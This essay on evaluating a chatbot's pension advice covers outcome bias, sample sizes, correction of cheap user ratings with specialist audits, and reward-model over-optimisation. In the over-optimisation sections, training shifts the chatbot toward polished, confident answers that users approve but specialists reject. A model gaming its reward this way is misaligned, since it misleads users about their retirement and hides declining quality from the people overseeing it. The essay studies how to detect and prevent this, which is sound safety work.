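Baron and Hershey anticipated this distinction by separating what only the decision-maker knew from what the judge also knows. If a judge cannot see what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable clue that the decision was careless, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. If the judge has the same facts, the result adds no information about the quality of the decision. Their experiments gave participants all the facts, so any effect of the outcome on participants' judgements was a mistake. A later paper by the same two researchers criticised other studies of judging by outcomes for failing to show that it was a bias. Lipshitz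 (1995) replied to that paper in *Judgment by Outcomes*.

For the office worker's pension, the test is whether the chatbot knew the deciding fact or should have found it out:

| Advice | What happened | What the chatbot had to go on | Does the result count against the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Charges consumed much of the growth | The fund's published charges, which it left out | Yes |
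| Stay | She died at 67 of a heart condition | A letter from her doctor describing the condition | Yes, if it ignored the letter |
| Stay | She died at 67 in a road accident | Nothing | No |
| Move | Share prices fell by a third the next year | General knowledge that this can happen | Only if it failed to warn her |

In the first two rows, the evidence against the advice was available on the day the chatbot gave it, and the result only prompts someone to look for it.

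Many results are a mixture, and probability gives a rough idea of how much they should change a judge's mind. Suppose a specialist has read the file and is 84% sure that the advice was sound. Sound advice of this kind fails 30% of the time and unsound advice fails 40% of the time. After a failure, the odds that it was sound fall from 5.25 to

5.25 × 0.30 / 0.40 = 3.94

which is a probability of 80%. For her confidence to fall from 84% to 44%, unsound advice would have to fail nearly seven times as often as sound advice. Those two figures are the shares of Dutch doctors who approved of the abdominal care, which is not the same as one person's confidence, but a drop of that size suggests that they read far too much into a single ending.

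### How much one result is worth

Results become more useful as they accumulate. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck when you don't know how many are red, so you learn something from each draw. Similarly, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* argues that judging by results can work well, but that people who cannot risk repeated trial and error should judge a choice by what it could be expected to achieve at the time. The worker with one pension cannot take that risk. A company with thousands of users might be able to, though it would need results from many of them.

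Suppose one piece of advice succeeds for 70% of people and another for 60%. The company gives each to one person and labels the advice that succeeded "better".

| Better advice | Worse advice | Chance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.70 × 0.40 = 28% | Correct |
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% | Wrong |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% | Tie |
| Fails | Fails | 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% | Tie |

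More than half of the pairs are ties. Of the 46% that produce a label, 18/46, or 39%, favour the worse advice.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about this many people for each piece of advice:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.45}{0.01} \approx 350$$

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two success rates. Because the gap between them is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many people.

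| Success rates | People needed for each piece of advice |
|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | about 90 |
| 70% and 60% | about 350 |
| 70% and 65% | about 1,400 |
| 70% and 69% | about 33,000 |

In this training set 39% of the labels are wrong, but these errors do less damage than a habit shared by the raters would. Among the pairs with a label, the log-odds in favour of the better advice are ln(28/18) = 0.44, which equals the difference between the log-odds of success for the two pieces of advice, 0.85 and 0.41. With enough pairs, a reward model would therefore rank the two correctly and learn the right gap between them. If raters share a habit of judging answers by how confident they sound, they can put the worse answer ahead however many of them vote.

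Judging advice by its results takes many more cases than asking specialists. If five specialists each have an 80% chance of picking the better answer, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. To match that accuracy using results, the company would need about 120 pairs of people, and would have to wait for all 240 to find out how they had fared.

Labels based on who did better can also be wrong in a way that more data will not cure, because they ignore how much better. Suppose that moving a pension leaves nine people in ten $1,000 a year better off than staying, and the tenth $20,000 a year worse off. On average, moving costs them

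0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $20,000 = −$1,100 a year

But it wins 90% of the comparisons, so a reward model would score it 2.2 points higher. The company can avoid this by averaging the amounts instead of counting wins, but it still needs enough cases for the rare disasters to appear. In a group of 20 people who moved, there is a 12% chance that none suffered the large loss.

### Who reveals the result

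So far the two pieces of advice have gone to similar people. In practice, we see the result of advice only when someone follows it, and people who follow one recommendation may differ from those who follow another.

Suppose staying in the pension scheme works out for 80% of people with other savings and 50% of people without. Moving works out for 70% and 40% respectively, ten percentage points worse for both groups. People with savings are more willing to risk moving.

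| | With savings | Without savings | Share of followers with savings | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 80% | 50% | 30% | 59% |
| Move | 70% | 40% | 80% | 64% |

In the company's records, moving looks five points better. This error is systematic, so the estimate would be just as wrong with a million users as with a thousand. The company could compare savers only with other savers, but it would have to know who has savings, and know everything else that affects both the choice and the result. That could include health, a spouse's income and caution, which many users will not have mentioned.

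In the British trial of GPT-4o, people who followed the chatbot's suggestions rated them higher than people who did not, even when they had only talked about hobbies. Differences between people may also explain this result.

Results have other causes too, and some of them affect everyone at once. Most advice to move a pension would look wise after a long rise in share prices and reckless after a crash. The formula for correlated errors among reviewers also applies here. If the results of 350 people who moved have an average correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as ten independent results, and adding more people from the same years would hardly help.

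### Hiding the outcome from reviewers

Warning reviewers about outcome bias does not seem to work. Van Sassen and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers who knew about the bias were still influenced by it. The alternative is to withhold the outcome from reviewers, as a commentary on AHRQ PSNet recommends for classifying diagnostic mistakes. Under that proposal, an independent panel would assess each step of the care against evidence-based criteria.

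*An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care* (Graber, Hartz and colleagues, 2005) provides some evidence against the worry that reviewers will be too lenient if they do not know about the harm that followed. A woman of 35 went to hospital with severe abdominal pain. Her doctor treated her for gastroenteritis and constipation, and she died of a perforated ulcer. The researchers summarised her record up to a few hours before her death and sent it to other doctors without telling them what happened next. Sixteen of 18 community doctors and all 16 academic doctors judged the care substandard.

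The community doctors could probably guess the outcome, though, because the summary described her getting worse and they knew that the researchers were testing a way to improve the malpractice system. If a company sent its specialists only the conversations that had led to complaints, they too would know that each one had ended badly, so the company would have to mix in conversations that ended well. This would also uncover bad advice that happened to do no harm. Plaum and colleagues point out that hospitals miss this kind of mistake when they investigate only bad outcomes.

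Blinding also hides useful facts. Suppose a pension scheme collapses, and its accounts already showed a deficit on the day a client was advised to stay. A reviewer who never sees those accounts may approve the advice. The company can add the accounts to the file and leave out the collapse. But it should search just as hard for missing documents in cases that ended well, or reviewers will be able to tell from a thick file that the case ended badly.

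Using a language model as the reviewer does not remove the problem. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites work by Matsuura and colleagues in which language models compared patients' medical histories differently depending on the outcome the models were given. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a related weakness, in which a model overlooks faulty reasoning because the final result is correct. Even when a model is not given the outcome, its training data may include it. For example, a model trained on data up to 2026 may mark down a 2024 answer for failing to predict how markets moved in 2025.

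### Showing many outcomes, or assigning advice at random

Hindsight ratings are much less noisy if raters see the average of many simulated futures instead of one. With the success rates above, if raters saw a single simulated result for each piece of advice, the worse advice would look better in 39% of the decided cases. If they saw the average of 1,000 results for each, the worse advice would almost never look better, provided that the simulator had the success rates roughly right.

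Raters can still judge a choice unfairly when they are shown what the other choice would have led to. Baron and Hershey also asked people to judge a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision to take the $200 scored 15.1 if he learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if he learned that it would have paid $300. A rater who compares staying and moving in a single future with a booming market would probably be similarly unfair to the advice to stay. This is less likely if the rater sees how often each choice does better, and by how much.

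A company can learn from real results by assigning advice at random. It would choose a question on which specialists disagree, give half of the users who ask it one defensible answer and the other half another, and compare the two groups' results. The comparison would include users who didn't follow the advice, because people who choose to follow one answer may differ from those who choose to follow the other.

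Including people who don't follow the advice makes the measured difference between the groups smaller. If three-quarters of users follow it, as in the British trial, and the rest do what they would have done anyway, a ten-point difference shrinks to 7.5 points. The company then needs about 630 people in each group instead of 350. Random assignment also doesn't shorten the wait for outcomes or correct for a market boom that favours one side throughout the trial. It is defensible only when nobody has good reason to think that one answer is worse.

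### Scoring the advice and the result separately

A company can keep two separate records for each case. Specialists score the advice without knowing the outcome, and someone else records what happened. The score for the advice then stays the same whether the market later crashes or booms. Only a fact that was available when the chatbot gave the advice, such as the charges it left out, would justify revising that score.

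The second record still matters, because a judge who sees only the advice can be wrong in a consistent direction. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) compared several systems that recommend a series of interventions. An AI judge gave its highest ranking to the system with the worst results, apparently because that system recommended too much in fluent language. The results were calculated with a formula, not observed in real people, and the paper used too few judges and tasks to show how common such reversals are.

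Comparing specialists' ratings with outcomes over many cases can expose a mistaken convention that the specialists share. Suppose they review 2,000 old conversations without knowing the outcomes and approve the advice in half of them. Of the people who received approved advice, 60% did well, compared with 62% of those who received rejected advice. No single case would justify changing a rating. But if the two groups were otherwise similar and their results were independent, it would be unlikely that approved advice raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points over rejected advice, and the company would have good reason to question the specialists' criteria.

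## Can a few trusted checks correct many cheap ratings?

Specialists can judge some of a chatbot's pension answers, but not all of them. Legal aid reviewers in England take up to about 70 minutes a file. At that pace, specialists would need about 470 hours to judge 400 pension answers and nearly 12,000 hours to judge 10,000. Users will rate 10,000 answers for free. The practical dispute is whether the 400 specialist judgements can correct the 10,000 user ratings. The specialist judgements can show how good the answers are on average, but using them for training is harder, because training changes the answers the chatbot gives.

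### Correcting an average

Suppose users approve 80% of 10,000 pension answers. The company picks 400 of these at random and has specialists judge them. In 22% of the 400 cases, the specialists reject an answer that the user approved, and in 4% they approve one that the user rejected. The corrected approval rate is

80% − 22% + 4% = 62%

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning model. For an average, the estimate is

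$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)$$

Here f is the cheap rating, Y is the trusted one, N is 10,000 and n is 400. The first term is the average cheap rating, and the second is the average difference between trusted and cheap ratings in the audited cases. The cheap ratings don't have to be accurate, because the second term measures their bias and removes it. Survey statisticians had long used much the same estimator.

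The 95% margin depends on how much the differences vary:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2276}{400} + \frac{0.16}{10{,}000}} = 4.7 \text{ points}$$

The specialists would probably approve between 57% and 67% of all the answers. But their 400 verdicts alone would also give about 62%, with a margin of 4.8 points, so the 10,000 user ratings have added almost nothing. *PPI++* (2023) reduces the margin by adjusting how much weight the user ratings get. In this example the best weight is about a half, which brings the margin down to 4.3 points. Matching that with specialists alone would take about 490 reviews, so the user ratings save the company about 90 reviews.

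Cheap ratings save far more work when they are usually right. If specialists disagreed with users in only 5% of cases (users too generous in 4%, too harsh in 1%), the margin of error would be 2.3 points, and specialists alone would need about 1,300 reviews to match it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor cheap ratings make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. The method is therefore safe to use on pension ratings, but it saves the least work where lay raters make the most mistakes.

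### Why the audited cases must be random

Companies tend to investigate complaints, so suppose this one audited only answers that users had rejected. Specialists would approve a fifth of them, so the average difference between specialist and user ratings would be +20 points. Adding that to the users' 80% approval rate would give 100%, wrongly implying that every answer was good.

The company can give cases different chances of selection, as long as it knows each chance and adjusts for it. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) select more of the cases about which a model is uncertain. A case with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts twice as much as one with a one-in-five chance. On data from opinion surveys, a census and protein research, this method gave the same precision with far fewer trusted labels.

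The gain depends on the model being uncertain where its predictions are likely to be wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimate very noisy. Ma and Candès try to avoid this by learning a sampling plan from the data (*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, 2026). In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), targeted questions worked well with simulated raters but did no better than random ones with labels from real crowd workers.

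A reward model that has learned to favour confident answers will show little uncertainty when it scores confident but wrong pension advice, so choosing which answers to check by the model's uncertainty could miss that advice. It would be safer to choose them by what they recommend, such as giving up a guaranteed income.

### From an average to a training signal

The 62% measures how well the company's chatbot is doing, but the company can't use it to decide which answers to encourage. For that, the company has to correct the comparisons that train the reward model.

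Simply adding the specialists' votes to the users' votes achieves little. In the example from the start, Stay got 30% of the votes from raters who went by confidence and 80% from informed raters. Adding 400 informed votes to 10,000 confidence-based votes raises Stay's share only to 32%.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct the training loss instead, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts the raters' choices:

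corrected loss = loss on all cheap labels − (loss on the audited pairs' cheap labels − loss on their trusted labels)

For the pension pair, this correction adds the 50-percentage-point difference between the two groups to the 30% of cheap ratings that favored Stay, giving 80%. The reward model then scores Stay 1.39 points higher, the same lead it would have if informed raters had cast every vote.

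The researchers tested the correction on three tasks, using AI judges they had deliberately biased, for example towards longer summaries. These judges agreed with the trusted labels 63% to 67% of the time. A fifth of the labels were trusted. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat a fixed set of comparison answers.

| Task | Labels simply mixed | Corrected | All labels trusted |
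|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summarising | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap. With only 5% of the summary labels trusted (about 740), it raised the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5%, but the gain was only 0.4 points when measured by a second AI judge that had played no part in training. The trusted labels came from AI models, so the experiment shows that a small sample can move training towards a chosen standard, but it doesn't show that the standard was right.

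A full correction is only as precise as the small trusted sample allows. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore apply only part of it when the cheap labels are nearly unbiased. If B is the bias of the cheap labels and V is the variance of the fully corrected estimate, the best share of the correction to apply is approximately

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + V}$$

In the pension audit, B is 0.18 and V is about 0.0005, so the company should apply nearly 99% of the correction. If the bias were two points and the variance were the same, it should apply about 45%.

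To test this, the researchers trained reward models on a collection of about 78,000 comparisons. With only 1% of the labels trusted and a fifth of the others flipped at random, their method predicted 77% of held-out choices correctly. The fully corrected method reached 70%, and the trusted labels alone reached 64%. They also used existing reward models as cheap raters, this time with 5% of the labels trusted:

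| Cheap rater's agreement with people | Trusted labels only | Simply mixed | Partly corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Simple mixing did worse than the trusted labels alone once the cheap rater was poor enough. The five-point gain in the last row is odd, though, because ratings no better than a coin toss contain no useful information. The gain must have some other cause, so small differences between methods in this table should be read with caution.

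### Allowing for each rater's errors

A company could also estimate how reliable each kind of rater is. In the formula that *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses, w is the chance that a label passes on the true preference instead of its opposite. If p is the true share of preferences for Stay, the expected share of votes for Stay is

$$wp + (1-w)(1-p)$$

Suppose an audit shows that users pass on the right preference 60% of the time, and 55% of them vote for Stay. Solving for p, the share of right preferences that favor Stay, gives 75%, so a narrow majority of poor raters points to a clear preference. But if the audit covered only 100 comparisons, the 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so w, the true rate at which users pass on the right preference, could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. If w were 70%, p would be about 63%, and if w were 50%, the votes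 would contain no information about p.

Some methods estimate reliability without an audit. The Dawid–Skene method infers each rater's errors by comparing raters' labels on the same items. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for raters with different error patterns, but, like latent class analysis, it can score raters as accurate because they share a habit. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* relies on most comparisons being correct, which may not be true when people compare pension advice. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive users are and filters out careless ones, but an attentive user may still know nothing about pensions.

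The company also has to record who gave each rating. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when users have different preferences, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average preference from anonymous comparisons. Even with that record, one reliability score per rater may be too crude. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* criticises such scores for staying the same across contexts. The office worker, for example, is a better judge of whether an answer is clear than of whether its growth forecast is sensible.

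Correcting ratings for a guessed bias can make them worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected an AI judge for favouring long summaries, but people rated the longer summaries higher too. After the correction, the judge's success at picking the best summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43. A company that penalised every confident pension answer could make the same mistake, since confident answers are often right.

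### Sending the hard cases to experts

Another approach is to leave easy comparisons to cheap raters and send the rest to people who know more. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model labels every pair and a reward model learns from those labels. People then relabel some of the pairs where the reward model's scores contradict the label or are nearly equal, and the cycle repeats. On a set of summaries and a set of conversations, the labels became about as accurate as full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human work.

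*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 comparisons with both human and AI labels to train a model that predicts which mixture of the two would produce the best reward model. The selected mixture beat either source alone, and human labels helped most on requests that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Experts can also step in during training. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a more expensive AI judge fills that role, taking the cases that the reward model is uncertain about.

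All of these methods need cheap raters to be mostly right about the cases that look easy. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues check this, but with people's judgements on less than 0.1% of the data. In the pension case, the lay raters and the reward model could both confidently prefer the advice to move, so that pair of answers would never reach an expert. A company that sends only some cases to experts still needs them to check a random sample of the rest.

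### Why an old audit stops working

A correction describes the answers that the specialists saw. Training then produces different answers, and it favours whatever the reward model overrates.

Suppose the chatbot writes two kinds of pension answer. Users approve 74% of its measured answers and specialists approve 77%. It also writes polished answers with a confident forecast, of which users approve 94% and specialists only 27%. The company audits the chatbot, then trains it on the users' ratings:

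| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Polished answers | 30% | 80% |
| Users approve | 80% | 90% |
| Estimate using the old 18-point correction | 62% | 72% |
| Specialists would approve | 62% | 37% |

The company would think its advice had improved by ten points when it had become 25 points worse. Users and specialists have kept the same standards, and only the mix of answers has changed.

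If the company recorded the kind of each audited answer, it could reweight the old audit to match the new mix and get the correct 37%. Xia and colleagues use such weights when trusted labels come from a different model's answers. Some of their methods limit the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25, and results got worse with a wider range. The company would need to give polished answers a weight of 2.7. And if training taught the chatbot something new, such as inventing a quotation from the regulator, the old audit would contain no such answers to reweight.

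Researchers call the underlying problem over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large reward model in the role of the human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained language models to score well on the smaller ones. The score from the large model rose at first and later fell. When the language model wrote n answers and kept the one the small reward model liked best, the gain followed

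$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d measures how far the model's answers have moved from where they started, and α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gain peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. By d = 4 the gain has disappeared, and after that the model is worse than when it started.

Training the reward models on more comparisons helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Penalizing the adviser for moving too far from the starting model had only the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that dropping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem either.

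Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of data can support. With M comparisons and a limit K on how far the model may move, the gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the achievable gain by only 41%. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. It gives some support for using small trusted samples, because the last hundred thousand comparisons add so little. But it accounts only for random errors by raters, not for a shared preference for the wrong answer. It also implies that a company with few trusted comparisons should let training change its chatbot only slightly.

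### Repeating the audit

The remedy is to train for a while, collect trusted judgements of the new model's answers, and refit the reward model before training further. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried this for four rounds with small models and a simulated rater, collecting comparisons on 1,000 requests in each round. Over-optimisation tended to shrink with each round. Reward models trained on comparisons from every round so far did much better than those trained only on the latest ones, perhaps because the older data still covered mistakes that a model might make again. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

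Frankel and colleagues go further by collecting trusted scores on fresh answers at every training step. With trusted scores for 5% of the questions, their model solved 72.1% of a set of school mathematics problems. With scores for 30%, it solved 75.2%. Software can mark a mathematics answer immediately, but a pension specialist needs about an hour to mark one piece of advice, so a company would have to train its adviser in rounds and wait for the specialists' scores between rounds.

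### A plan for the pension case

The following plan is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. No company is known to have tried it. Training proceeds in short rounds, and after each one the company collects these judgements:

| Source | What it covers | How many, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Whether the answer was clear and took account of what they had said | Every conversation, straight away |
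| Pension specialists | The old and new versions' answers to the same question | 400 random questions after each round, plus 100 in which the new version recommended a transfer |
| Second specialists, paid in a different way | The same answers, without the first verdict | 100 of the random questions, plus every transfer that the first specialist approved |
| Planted cases | Invented clients whose right answer is clear | 300 after each round |
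| Follow-up | What the user did, what it cost and what she has learned since | After one month, one year and five years, then every five years |

The specialists see the scheme's accounts and anything else the user supplied, but not the user's rating, which version wrote which answer, or what happened afterwards. Each specialist first writes down her own recommendation and the income she expects the user to have at 65, 75 and 85 under each choice. If the two specialists disagree, a third decides. The company leaves any pair still in doubt out of training.

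User ratings help choose only between answers that make the same recommendation. The specialists' verdicts correct how the reward model scores the recommendation itself. Each new batch of verdicts is used first to measure the version that has just finished training, and only then added to the training data. This order matters because, according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, using the same cases to train a model and to correct its errors makes the margins of error too narrow.

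Any one of three results would stop the run:

- The specialists' verdicts leave open a fall in approval of more than five points. If their verdict differs between the old and new answers on 15% of the 400 questions, the margin is 3.8 points, so even an observed fall of 1.3 points is enough to stop.
- The gap between users' approval and specialists' approval grows by more than five points. In the example of the polished answers, it grew from 18 points to 53.
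- The chatbot tells even one planted client to give up a guaranteed income that she clearly needs.

The first rule is strict because if the company stopped only when it had proof of harm, a version three points worse would usually pass, and so might the next one. This strictness would cause some unnecessary stops. The random reviews alone would take about 1,900 hours over four rounds, at 70 minutes a question, or roughly a year's work for one specialist.

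After stopping a training round, the company goes back to the previous version, adds the rejected answers and the specialists' verdicts to the reward model's data, and shortens the next round.

The follow-up comes too late to stop most training runs, but it can correct the specialists. At one month, the company learns whether the user moved her pension and whether the chatbot left out a charge that was already in her documents. At one year, it can see the charges she has paid, which are at best a proxy for her income in old age. At five years, it can compare users whose advice the specialists approved with similar users whose advice they rejected. If the first group has done no better, the company should have people outside the profession review the specialists' criteria before it trains on their verdicts again.
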